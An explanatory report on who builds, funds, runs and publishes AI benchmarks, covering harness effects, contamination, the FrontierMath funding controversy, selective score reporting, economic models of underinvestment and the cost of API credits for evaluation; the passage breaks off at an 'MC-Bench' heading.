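# How AI developers fund outside benchmarks, and how some benchmarks gain influence

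## Who makes, pays for, runs and reads AI benchmarks

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be physics exam questions, software bugs to fix, or requests from a simulated customer. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right.

Developers are the companies and laboratories that train and release AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An evaluator is the person or organisation that runs a test on a model and reports the result. Developers often evaluate their own models. A third-party benchmark is built or run by an organisation other than the developer, such as a university, a nonprofit or a government agency. It still counts as third-party if the developer pays for it, and developers do pay for some of the outside tests that the public uses to judge their models.

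### From the first task to the published score

Terminal-Bench, which tests whether a model can get work done at a computer's command line, has 89 tasks in fields such as scientific computing, security and system administration. People wrote and verified each one. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the four parts of a task: a written instruction, a sealed-off software environment for the model to work in, automatic checks of whether the model has done the job, and a reference solution showing one valid way to do it. Question-and-answer benchmarks need less infrastructure. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and most of the labour went into writing hard questions and checking the answers. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes four ways to get a test built: a government builds it alone, a government works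 with contractors, an outside group builds it on a grant, or an AI company builds it.

A finished set of tasks still needs a harness, meaning the software, prompts and tools used to run a model on them. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation that runs benchmarks and publishes the results, found that several widely used implementations of GPQA Diamond differ in how they word the instruction and in their default temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. When Epoch AI varied both for one of OpenAI's open models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has so few questions that chance could explain this spread.

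The harness matters far more on agentic benchmarks, where a model takes many steps with tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, changing only the harness shifted the result by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Whoever picks the harness can therefore influence the score, and no settled convention limits the choice. In early 2026 the US standards agency NIST invited comments on draft guidance with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which says that consistent practices for evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

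The evaluator also needs access to the model, usually through the developer's programming interface, or API. The developer charges by use, so the bill grows with the length of the tasks and the number of repeat runs. API credits are free or discounted use that a developer gives in place of cash. Companies that resell access also give credits. OpenRouter supplied them for part of Epoch AI's work on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI disclosed this at the end of its article and stated that it had kept full editorial control.

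Once tasks are public, they or close copies can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. This problem is called contamination. The usual defence is a held-out set of test items that the builders keep from developers, so that nobody can train or tune a model on them. NIST (2026) has started a programme in which developers volunteer their models and the agency tests them on data the developers never see. However, secrecy may not bring scores into line with what users get. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a computer simulation of the market for AI models and found that private test items narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They offer the result as a hypothesis to test on real data.

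Scores then reach the public in two main ways. Developers publish selected scores in the release announcement for a new model and more in its system card, a longer technical and safety document. *SLR-Eval* (2026) found results on public coding benchmarks in 39 releases by six developers within a single year. Outside bodies also publish their own scores. One of them, Artificial Analysis, runs every widely available model through the same set of tests. Its records cover 785 model versions from 64 developers, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). A benchmark reaches saturation when the leading models all score so high that it is no longer useful for comparing them.

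### Who acts on the scores

Developers also read benchmark results closely, including their rivals', and adjust their training in response. Dave and colleagues argue that customers use scores as a proxy for abilities they cannot assess directly. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) add in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that relying on published results saves the computing power needed to run the tests.

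Dave and colleagues assume in their simulation that investors and other funders move money toward high scorers, and that journalists amplify some results and pass over others. They did not measure how strongly either group responds. Regulators' use of tests is easier to document because it is written into law. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to identify models that pose a systemic risk. In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit of their compliance (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Such an audit covers much more than benchmark scores, but the law creates demand for paid outside evaluators.

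### Building, paying, running and publishing

Every published score involves four jobs: building the test, paying for it, running the model on it and publishing the result. One organisation can do all four, but often several share them, and then "independent" may apply to only some of the jobs.

In an invented example, a developer pays a university law faculty $300,000 to write 400 problems in tax law. The developer's engineers then test its next model on the problems, using a harness they designed. The company publishes the score, 81%, in the release announcement, with the faculty's name beside it. Outsiders wrote the problems, but the developer paid for them, ran the test and published the result. A month later, a nonprofit buys API access at the list price, runs the same problems with a simpler harness, and publishes a score of 72%. Outsiders have now written the test, run it and published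 the result, but the problems would not exist without the developer's money. Both figures are scores on a third-party benchmark, and a reader who knew only that could not tell which one the developer produced.

People who work on evaluation already treat some of these jobs as separate. A guide to good practice from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out how to build a test and how to interpret the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over a test's design from authority over the resources it needs, including computing power, funding and access to the models. Its main example is a joint exercise on AI agents that several governments held in 2025. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United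 Kingdom led the testing, and no document records Kenya running a model.

Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that groups which designed a test without controlling its resources never had more than partial independence. The sample is small and favours well-documented projects, but the paper's rule for classifying resources is useful well outside Africa. A philanthropic grant counts as being in the evaluator's hands, because the funder cannot take it back at will during the funded period. Credits from a provider count as only partly in the evaluator's hands. A dollar of credit may buy as many test runs as a dollar of grant money, but an evaluator who depends on credits has more reason to worry about whether the provider will supply more.

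A developer is in an even stronger position when an outsider tests its model before release. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that such testing typically happens because the developer agrees to it or commissions and pays for it, and that the developer controls the terms in both cases. Some of these authors work for evaluation organisations and have a stake in the question. Commissioned testing is an issuer-pays arrangement, a term from credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond pays the agency that rates it.

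### How much testing comes from outside

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on funding. It covers 75 public system cards for frontier models, the most capable ones available, and identifies the evaluator and that evaluator's funders for every evaluation cited. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The other 166 or so came from outside, an average of just over two per system card.

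Developers used the same few outside evaluators, some of which took money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The evaluators' funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it was significantly more concentrated than a random allocation of funders would have produced. This does not prove that a funder influenced a result, but a decision by one or two funders could affect a large part of the outside testing that appears in system cards.

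The mapping can include only what evaluators and funders disclose, so its count of evaluators that receive money from AI developers is a minimum. It is harder to tell how undisclosed funding would change the concentration figure, because it might come from funders already in the mapping or from new ones.

Epoch AI is fairly open about its funding, but readers cannot work out what share of its income comes from the AI developers among its clients. Its *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with amounts. Of roughly $50 million in itemised gifts since 2022, about $48 million came from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving. A second list, which gives no amounts, covers collaborations and consultations, including work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It also includes FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded.

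Others also report a shortage of outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a few specialised private evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, and a few government agencies, all dealing with the handful of developers that choose to take part. That description concerns assessments of dangerous capabilities and similar risks. Outsiders do much more of the work on other subjects.

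One such subject is the social effects of AI, which the 2025 study by Reuel and colleagues divides into seven categories, including bias, privacy, environmental cost and the labour of content moderators. They collected 186 reports that developers issued at release and 248 sources from after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 mixed a developer's results for its own model with results for other companies' models. Annotators scored each report in each category from 0 to 3, with 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

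Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They found the third-party papers by searching for evaluations of bias, privacy and similar topics, and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so high marks for detail were to be expected. A release report has to cover everything about a model and may give bias one line. The marks also measure how fully a source reports its evaluation, so a poor test described in detail can score well. The stronger finding is that outsiders cannot evaluate some things at all, because only the developer knows how much energy a training run used or who moderated the data. Just 8% of the developers' release reports mentioned that labour. The researchers also interviewed ten people from model developers, one of whom said that such evaluations are often run only if they help the product or the business, or "if regulation forces us".

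Outsiders have a larger share in a count across all kinds of public sources than in the system cards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of model-benchmark pairs on agentic benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Outsiders supplied most of the rest. These figures are compatible with the 68% in the mapping because the two counts draw on different sources. Much of the larger collection comes from leaderboards and shared testing software, where one evaluator can post scores for hundreds of models, many of them minor, while the system cards show what developers choose to cite for their most important releases.

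Outside scores are plentiful, but they can rarely be used to check the developer's own. In 98.2% of the pairings, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. The documentation seldom helps explain why. For the 180 pairings with both a developer's result and an outsider's, the outsiders had documented 16.6% of the basic settings that another team would need to repeat the run, and the developers had documented none.

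## What a developer gains by paying for a test it does not own

AI developers can and do publish their own benchmarks. Paying an outside body instead means giving up some control, but the developer may get a score that outsiders trust, publicity, a hard target for its researchers, early access to the test items, influence over what the test measures, and goodwill among regulators and researchers. There are documented cases of developers getting trusted scores, publicity and early access. The evidence on influence and goodwill is much thinner.

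### Believed scores

Google paid Epoch AI to test Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that uses extra computing on hard problems. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports record scores on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, with 29% on Tiers 1–3, which run from advanced undergraduate work to early research, and 10% on the harder Tier 4. Epoch AI kept editorial control and used it to publish the model's failures too. Deep Think failed all ten attempts at each of two older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A mathematician who tried the model on eight challenges from his own research found that in six of them it cited work that did not exist or did not contain the claimed result. Readers have more reason to trust the record scores because Epoch AI published these failures beside them.

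Google DeepMind later had a second system tested under stricter conditions. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch AI entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers itself, while the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's working. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, a new high. The blind procedure rules out leaked problems, but the system probably also used more computing than earlier systems, so their scores are not directly comparable. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists this evaluation among its engagements with Google DeepMind. A developer cannot produce such evidence alone, because its value depends on someone else holding the problems.

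An outside test can also correct a developer's view of its model. *Data-Centric Governance* (2023) warns that a company rushing to capture a market will pressure its internal evaluators to approve products too early, and recommends independent testing bodies partly to protect against self-delusion.

Third-party evaluations are still unusual in some parts of the industry. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and found such an evaluation in only eight. An outside score therefore makes a release stand out, though many developers evidently think they can manage without one.

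### Publicity

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 with a score of 25% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had passed 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public only with that announcement. Building a test can attract coverage too. In May 2025, thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley to write problems for FrontierMath's Tier 4, according to a contributor's account in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). *Scientific American* and the *Financial Times* both covered the meeting.

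Nobody has put a reliable price on this attention, but what developers spend on taking tests gives some indication. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. A company willing to spend that much on one score could plausibly justify spending a similar sum to create a test on which it expects to do well.

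Financial markets provide weaker evidence. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) compared share prices around the releases of two Chinese models. DeepSeek R1 came out on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after usage data and outside analyses had circulated. Around the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in the rival Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35.1% and 17.1%. Taboga relied on an outside index to establish that Kimi K3 was close to the best models available. He treats the price movements as descriptive because both periods fell in earnings season and the second also overlapped with renewed escalation in the war between the United States and Iran. His figures also cannot separate the effect of a benchmark score from the effects of the model's price or the release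 itself.

### A research target and early access

Researchers learn little from a test that their model has nearly solved. FrontierMath was meant to stay difficult, and a contributor recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* a feeling at the launch that models would not exceed 5% for years. Within months, models scored between 10% and 25%. OpenAI also paid for harder problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

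Whether public scores redirect research is harder to establish. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) model developers as contestants who divide their investment among abilities such as mathematics and coding to win more head-to-head comparisons. In data from LM Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, they found that developers improved more in the categories where they trailed their rivals, though they kept some of their particular strengths. This could happen because leaderboards steer investment or because catching up is easier than staying ahead, and the researchers' own model includes such diminishing returns.

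A benchmark can also misdirect the developer that funds it. Dave and colleagues built their simulated market so that benchmarks gave more weight to reasoning and coding than customers did. A developer that follows scores in such a market makes improvements that its customers value less.

Any developer can target a well-known benchmark without helping to fund it, but early access to the problems benefits only the developers that get it. Epoch AI disclosed in its Deep Think article that OpenAI received the statements and solutions of 247 of the 300 problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, while most developers can see only twelve public samples from the whole benchmark. A team that has the problems can run every experimental version of a model on them, study the failures and decide what to fix, without sending an unreleased model to outsiders.

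The same access lets the developer train on the problems. A less obvious risk is that the developer tries many versions of a model and releases the one that scores best. Some of that version's lead will come from luck on those particular problems and will disappear on new ones.

### Influence and goodwill

A funder can influence a benchmark by choosing its subject, even if the individual problems are unbiased. OpenAI commissioned advanced mathematics problems from Epoch AI, so mathematical ability got a demanding new test and the publicity that comes with one, while a subject without a funder may get neither.

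Goodwill from regulators is the hardest benefit to document. Eriksson and colleagues, who work for the European Commission's research centre, say that several provisions of the EU's AI Act rely on benchmarks, including the accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems. They expect the Act's official board and scientific panel to help develop such tests. A developer that has already funded respected benchmarks has experience to offer these bodies, but it is unclear whether regulators view it more favourably as a result. There may also be a legal benefit. *Data-Centric Governance* suggests that an independent body's approval could help a company show that it evaluated its product with due care.

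A funding arrangement can create ill will among researchers. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath did not know the details of OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have told them more systematically, and it contacted contributors individually to answer their concerns.

### The costs, and the in-house alternative

The first cost is the fee, which Epoch AI aims to set at least as high as industry consultants' rates so that it does not subsidise its partners. A benchmark also needs maintenance after the original payment. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected and 12 removed problems across all four tiers. Coefficient Giving had contributed $70,000 for improvements in 2025, and OpenAI commissioned an audit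 of the data in 2026.

Rivals can benefit too. When Deep Think set its records, Google got favourable publicity from a benchmark that OpenAI had paid for. An evaluator with editorial control may also publish findings that the client would have preferred to keep private.

A test built in-house avoids most of these problems. The developer's staff can fit it to their product, keep the items secret, rerun it whenever they like and drop it if the results disappoint. It also works well as a research target. However, outsiders have less reason to believe the score. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* identifies conflicts of interest as a key difficulty when companies assess their own models. *VERA-MH* (2026), which presents a benchmark for the safety of AI in mental health, discusses companies that release a new model together with a new test. There can be a good reason to do this, for example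 if the model has saturated all the older tests. But if the new model also gets the highest score, the developer may have optimised it for the test during training.

A developer can therefore get early access and influence from an in-house test. An outside test mainly adds independence, which the developer weakens if it also asks for early access and influence.

### Why a lone funder pays too little

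Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give an economic account of why companies underfund good benchmarks. They start from an equation for a model's score:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here s is the published score and q is the model's true quality, which nobody observes directly. ξ is systematic bias, such as inflation from contamination or from tuning a model to the test. ε is random noise, and B is the benchmark's validity. If B halves, the typical random error doubles.

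A test's validity depends on how well its items separate the leading models. An item does this best when its difficulty is near the limit of what those models can do, and it becomes less useful if it leaks into their training data. Validity therefore declines as models improve, even if no developer cheats, and somebody has to pay for harder items. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of replacing items rises steeply because few experts can write harder ones.

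Their evidence for this scarcity is pay data from micro1 on more than 1,000 professionals. The company recruits and supplies experts for AI training and evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that expert work is scarce and valuable. After controls for field, credentials and experience, the premium over workers' usual pay was about 28 percentage points larger for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. The data cover training and evaluation tasks in general, so they are only indirect evidence about the cost of writing benchmark questions.

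The argument about funding does not depend on these data. A valid benchmark helps customers, regulators and rival developers, most of whom pay nothing for it. Esposito and Zhang use α, a number between 0 and 1, for the share of the total value that a private producer captures. Society does best by investing until the next dollar produces a dollar of value. The private producer counts only α of that value, so it stops sooner. This result is the paper's Proposition 4, and it applies equally to a developer deciding how much to spend on an outside test.

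To see how large the shortfall can be, suppose that investing I dollars in a benchmark creates a total value of 2v√I, where v sets the scale. The square root means that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The next dollar adds v/√I, which equals one dollar when I = v², so v² is the best investment for society. A lone funder that captures a share α of the value stops when αv/√I equals one dollar, which gives I = α²v². If the ideal budget is $10 million and the funder captures 30% of the value, it spends 0.3² = 9% of the ideal, or $900,000. That $900,000 still produces 30% of the value that $10 million would, because the earliest dollars add the most.

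The economic case for pooled funds is that developers who decide together will spend closer to the ideal amount. Suppose that five developers could all contribute to this benchmark and each captures 15% of its value. If they act separately, each will add money only while its 15% share of the value from the next dollar is worth at least a dollar. They will all stop when total funding reaches 0.15² = 2.25% of the ideal, or $225,000, however they divide the bill. If they decide as one, they capture 75% of the value and spend 0.75² = 56% of the ideal, or about $5.6 million.

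These values of α are invented, and Esposito and Zhang list its real value as an open question. A different curve would change the percentages, but a funder that captures only part of the benefit would still spend too little.

The model also treats the funder's return as a share of the public benefit, which leaves out what a developer can gain from a launch headline or early access even when the test is poor. The model therefore predicts too little spending on validity, but developers could still spend heavily on benchmarks. Esposito and Zhang recognise this, and argue that private incentives produce too few independent tests and too many that flatter their makers.

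### The incentive to shape the test

Esposito and Zhang address this second problem in Proposition 5 of the same paper. They give each test item a weight and let a company put effort into increasing the weight of items that suit its model. The company gains more from this effort when more depends on the score and when the design process is easier to influence. They suggest that, in practice, a company is more likely to influence which items are included in the test than to change numerical weights.

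A hypothetical benchmark has 50 programming questions and 50 legal ones. The funder's model answers 80% of the programming questions and 40% of the legal questions correctly, for a total of 60%. A rival model gets 60% on each half, so the two tie. If the designers replace 20 legal questions with programming questions of the same difficulty, the funder's model rises to 68% and the rival stays at 60%. Every question is still fair, and someone checking the answers would find nothing wrong.

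The proposition describes an incentive and does not show that any developer has acted on it. Esposito and Zhang consider self-serving design normal wherever companies fund or control the tests of their own products, but they do not name a developer that has funded an outside benchmark and skewed it in this way. Their result implies that the incentive grows as regulators and customers give scores more weight.

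### Payment and credibility

The reaction to FrontierMath shows that paying for a benchmark can damage the credibility a developer hopes to gain from it. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that OpenAI's access to the problems had ruined the benchmark as a test of OpenAI's models. He was responding to Epoch AI's lead mathematician, who personally believed the 25% score and thought OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results. Romer countered that in a market where one company may end up dominant, a false claim needs to last only long enough to secure the lead, because customers will have nowhere else to go by the time it is exposed. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, also conclude that the arrangement undermined the conditions for trustworthy testing.

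Neither critique establishes that OpenAI trained on the problems. But the opportunity to do so was enough to damage credibility, because readers could not tell whether the 25% score was inflated.

If Romer is right about the incentives, developers can be expected to exaggerate their own scores. Epoch AI checked for this on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond by comparing developers' published scores with scores from its own runs. For each of eight developers, it used the best-performing model it had tested.

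| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, each by less than three points. None of the differences across all eight is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is probably rare.

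The comparison would have missed a modest exaggeration. Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, about what one would expect from a test with only 198 questions, so only a gap of roughly 4 to 6 points would have counted as significant. But the developers used the same questions, which removes much of that uncertainty from a direct comparison, so the significance test was probably too lenient. The comparison also covers only one benchmark and one model per developer.

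Anyone can obtain GPQA's questions and rerun the test, so a false claim is easy to catch. The agreement may therefore be partly due to outside checks, since a developer that expects others to repeat its test has good reason to report accurately. Few people can repeat a test on a private benchmark.

The gap was much larger on FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%, against the 25% OpenAI had announced. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates the new result to April 2025, four months after the announcement. Dataconomy reported several likely reasons, including differences in test setup, amount of computing and model version. OpenAI's published results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. The 25% may well have been accurate for the system OpenAI tested, but customers could not buy that system. The outside check was useful here because it measured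 the product on sale.

Outside evaluators can also remove differences between harnesses by running every model in the same way, which developers often do not do. Of the 40 reports in *The novelty exposed*, 22 took some or all of their rivals' scores from other documents, and only eight reran the rival models under a single setup.

### Choosing which accurate scores to publish

Accurate scores can still mislead if the developer chooses which ones to publish. Mistral had not reported a GPQA result, so Epoch AI's table uses a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven rows compare only results that developers had chosen to publish. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that developers can publish results from benchmarks on which their models do well and withhold weaker ones.

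Suppose two equally good models are tested on the same ten benchmarks, and each scores higher on five because of small random differences. If each developer publishes only the five scores that favor its model, both release announcements will contain correct numbers and show the developer's own model ahead on every benchmark listed.

Developers can also choose among results within one benchmark. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which convert text into numbers for uses such as search, on a leaderboard that lets contributors specify their own prompts. One model rose from fifth place to third when it had its best prompt and the others kept their defaults. The researchers could put any model in the study first by also giving its competitors their worst prompts. Meta reportedly made a similar choice with its Llama 4 models. Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist,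 said in an interview quoted by Branford and Kraft that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

Even an honest outside ranking tends to overstate the winner's performance, because the model in first place is more likely than the others to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) corrected for this effect on 14 benchmarks. The correction to the top score was more than one percentage point on seven. On 12, the leading group contained several models, so no single model was clearly first.

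A commissioned test does little to prevent selection bias if the developer decides which model to submit and when. Epoch AI prefers work that it can publish with full editorial independence, which makes it harder for a client to hide a bad result. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and have companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. For the Deep Think study, Google chose both Epoch AI as the evaluator and the model to be tested. Epoch AI had editorial control over everything in the resulting article, but readers still could not tell from it whether Google would have ordered the same study for a model that it expected to do badly.

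## API credits and free model access

API credits are probably the most common subsidy because they directly cover the cost of testing a model through its developer's API. If a developer gave cash for the same purpose, most of it would return to the developer as API fees.

### What a test run costs

Developers charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of a word. The cost of testing one model is:

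cost = tasks × trials × tokens per trial × price per token

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, the evaluator runs each task five times, and each run uses 200,000 tokens. The resulting 500 million tokens cost $7,500 at $15 per million. Testing ten models at the same price costs $75,000, and the evaluator has to pay again for each new release.

Developers charge more for output, the text a model writes, than for input, the text it reads. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. In many agent tests, most tokens are still input, because the software sends the model the whole history of its work at every step. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that handle construction finance, input makes up about 97% of the tokens. Running forty tasks five times each would cost about $57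 for Claude Opus 4.8 at list prices, and less than $3 for an open-weight model.

*EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents working on Earth systems and natural hazards, gives enough detail to show how it uses the formula. It applies a single price to each model's tokens.

| Model | Tokens per task | Price per million tokens | Total cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 161,600 | $50.00 | $3,272 | 85.0 |
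| GPT-5.6 Sol | 205,900 | $30.00 | $2,502 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 182,600 | $15.00 | $1,109 | 80.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 477,000 | $5.00 | $966 | 72.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 389,700 | $0.28 | $44 | 73.5 |

The totals work out to about 405 trials per model. DeepSeek V4 Flash used 2.4 times as many tokens per task as Claude Fable 5, but its price was so low that the whole run cost about 1/74 as much.

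### How reasoning models and agents changed the bill

Evaluators pay for the tokens in the long chains of intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer. In 2025 Artificial Analysis disclosed what it spent on running seven popular benchmarks. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that it spent $2,767 on OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and $109 on GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. o1 produced eight times as many tokens, at about three times the price per token. Artificial Analysis spent around $5,200 on 12 reasoning models, an average of about $433 each, and around $2,400 on more than 80 other models, an average of at most about $30 each.

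Agents can cost far more to evaluate. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 trials across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000. The average cost of one evaluation ranged from $13 on ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, to more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, which tests the use of websites. The harness also affected the cost. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and harness cost $171 and another cost $1,577, and their accuracy differed by two percentage points. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that after the team added more runs, the total reached about $46,000 for 242 runs, or about $190 a run.

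In November 2026 a team at Meta published *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a test with a much larger budget. The team asked nine models to write computer-checked proofs for 341 problems in advanced mathematics. They capped each model's spending at $200 per problem, for a maximum total of $613,800 at public API prices.

Meanwhile, the price of any fixed level of ability has dropped sharply, by 10 to 100 times within six to eighteen months according to a talk on Artificial Analysis's data summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its combined set of tests at about 40% of the cost per task, even though OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. A higher token price therefore does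 not always make a model more expensive to test than a rival's.

These savings help most when an evaluator is testing whether a cheap model can now do what last year's best model did. But most readers want scores for the newest models, and developers keep giving those models longer jobs. According to the same talk, agent tasks take 20 to 100 turns each, which adds to the token bill. Cost also depends on the effort setting. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at $0.82 per task on low effort, with costs up to four times higher at other settings.

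### Why credits are cheap to give

A developer that gives away $7,500 of credits spends less than that to provide them, because the list price also helps pay for training, staff and profit, while the extra cost of serving one more evaluator is mostly computing power. For example, the computing might cost $3,000. If the evaluator could not have paid, the developer spends $3,000 on a test of its model that would otherwise not have happened. If the evaluator would have bought the access anyway, the developer also loses $4,500 of margin, so the gift costs it the full $7,500. Credits are therefore cheapest to give to evaluators with little money. They cost more when computing capacity is short, because each free run may displace a paying customer's.

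Developers rarely reveal what serving a model costs them, but they sell the same models at very different prices. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests agents on forecasting world events, ran GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.6 through the developers' coding subscriptions at about $220 a month each, and estimated that the same runs through the API might have cost ten times more. This gap shows that the API list price can greatly overstate what a developer gives up by providing free access. It does not reveal the cost of computing, because a subscription may lose money on heavy users.

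Credits are also worth less than cash to the recipient because they expire and can be spent only on one developer's models, while a useful benchmark usually compares models from several developers.

### Who receives credits, and on what terms

In 2023 OpenAI offered people access to GPT-4 in return for contributing tests. Through its current programme for researchers, it offers up to $1,000 in API credits for work on subjects such as fairness, misuse and robustness, and does not ask for tests. The credits are valid for 12 months on any publicly available model. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and particularly encourages researchers with limited money to apply.

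Applicants must belong to a university or other research organisation, or to a nonprofit that does research. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says that reviewers check whether the proposal fits the company's research priorities and whether the applicant is genuine. Researchers who run out of credits must apply again, and they cannot transfer credits if they change university. A $1,000 grant would cover about 13% of the $7,500 example. It would have paid for nine runs of GPT-4o on Artificial Analysis's 2025 tests, or less than half a run of o1.

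Anthropic gives larger amounts, mainly to scientists who use its models in their own research. Through its AI for Science programme, it has offered up to $20,000 in credits for six months, judging applicants on scientific merit, potential impact, technical feasibility and biosecurity. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic raised the limit to $50,000 per project in 2026 and opened applications to any researcher. A biology benchmark might qualify, though the programme is meant to help people use Claude, Anthropic's model, rather than test it. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program suits safety benchmarks better because it provides free credits for research on AI safety and alignment.

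Some free access is of little use for benchmarking. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that OpenAI is giving 100,000 academics free access to its advanced models through 2027. This helps researchers who want to try a few hard questions by hand, but running thousands of trials automatically normally requires an API.

Neither of the two main credit programmes forbids researchers to publish low scores, but both companies' usage policies still apply. A researcher running a safety benchmark could therefore lose their account partway through, because such benchmarks may consist of requests that a model ought to refuse. Anthropic takes action when an account's prompts exceed its violation thresholds, and gives no exemption to people who deliberately try to break its safeguards. OpenAI can also suspend access, and directs researchers who think it has made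 a mistake to an appeal form.

Early access to unreleased models comes with tighter conditions. OpenAI invited safety researchers to try o3-mini and other forthcoming models, but its *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited them to safety research and barred them from using the outputs to train a model. OpenAI could stop access to any feature without notice. It could also read prompts and answers to enforce the terms, so an evaluator who ran a held-out test set would have exposed its questions to OpenAI. Anthropic excludes non-public models from its science programme and reserves them for a few testing partners.

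Paying customers can face restrictions as well. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), a benchmark of office work, withholds, for one row of its results, the name of the company that hosted the model, because the host's terms prohibit benchmarking. The researchers acknowledge that nobody else can fully reproduce that row.

### MC-Bench

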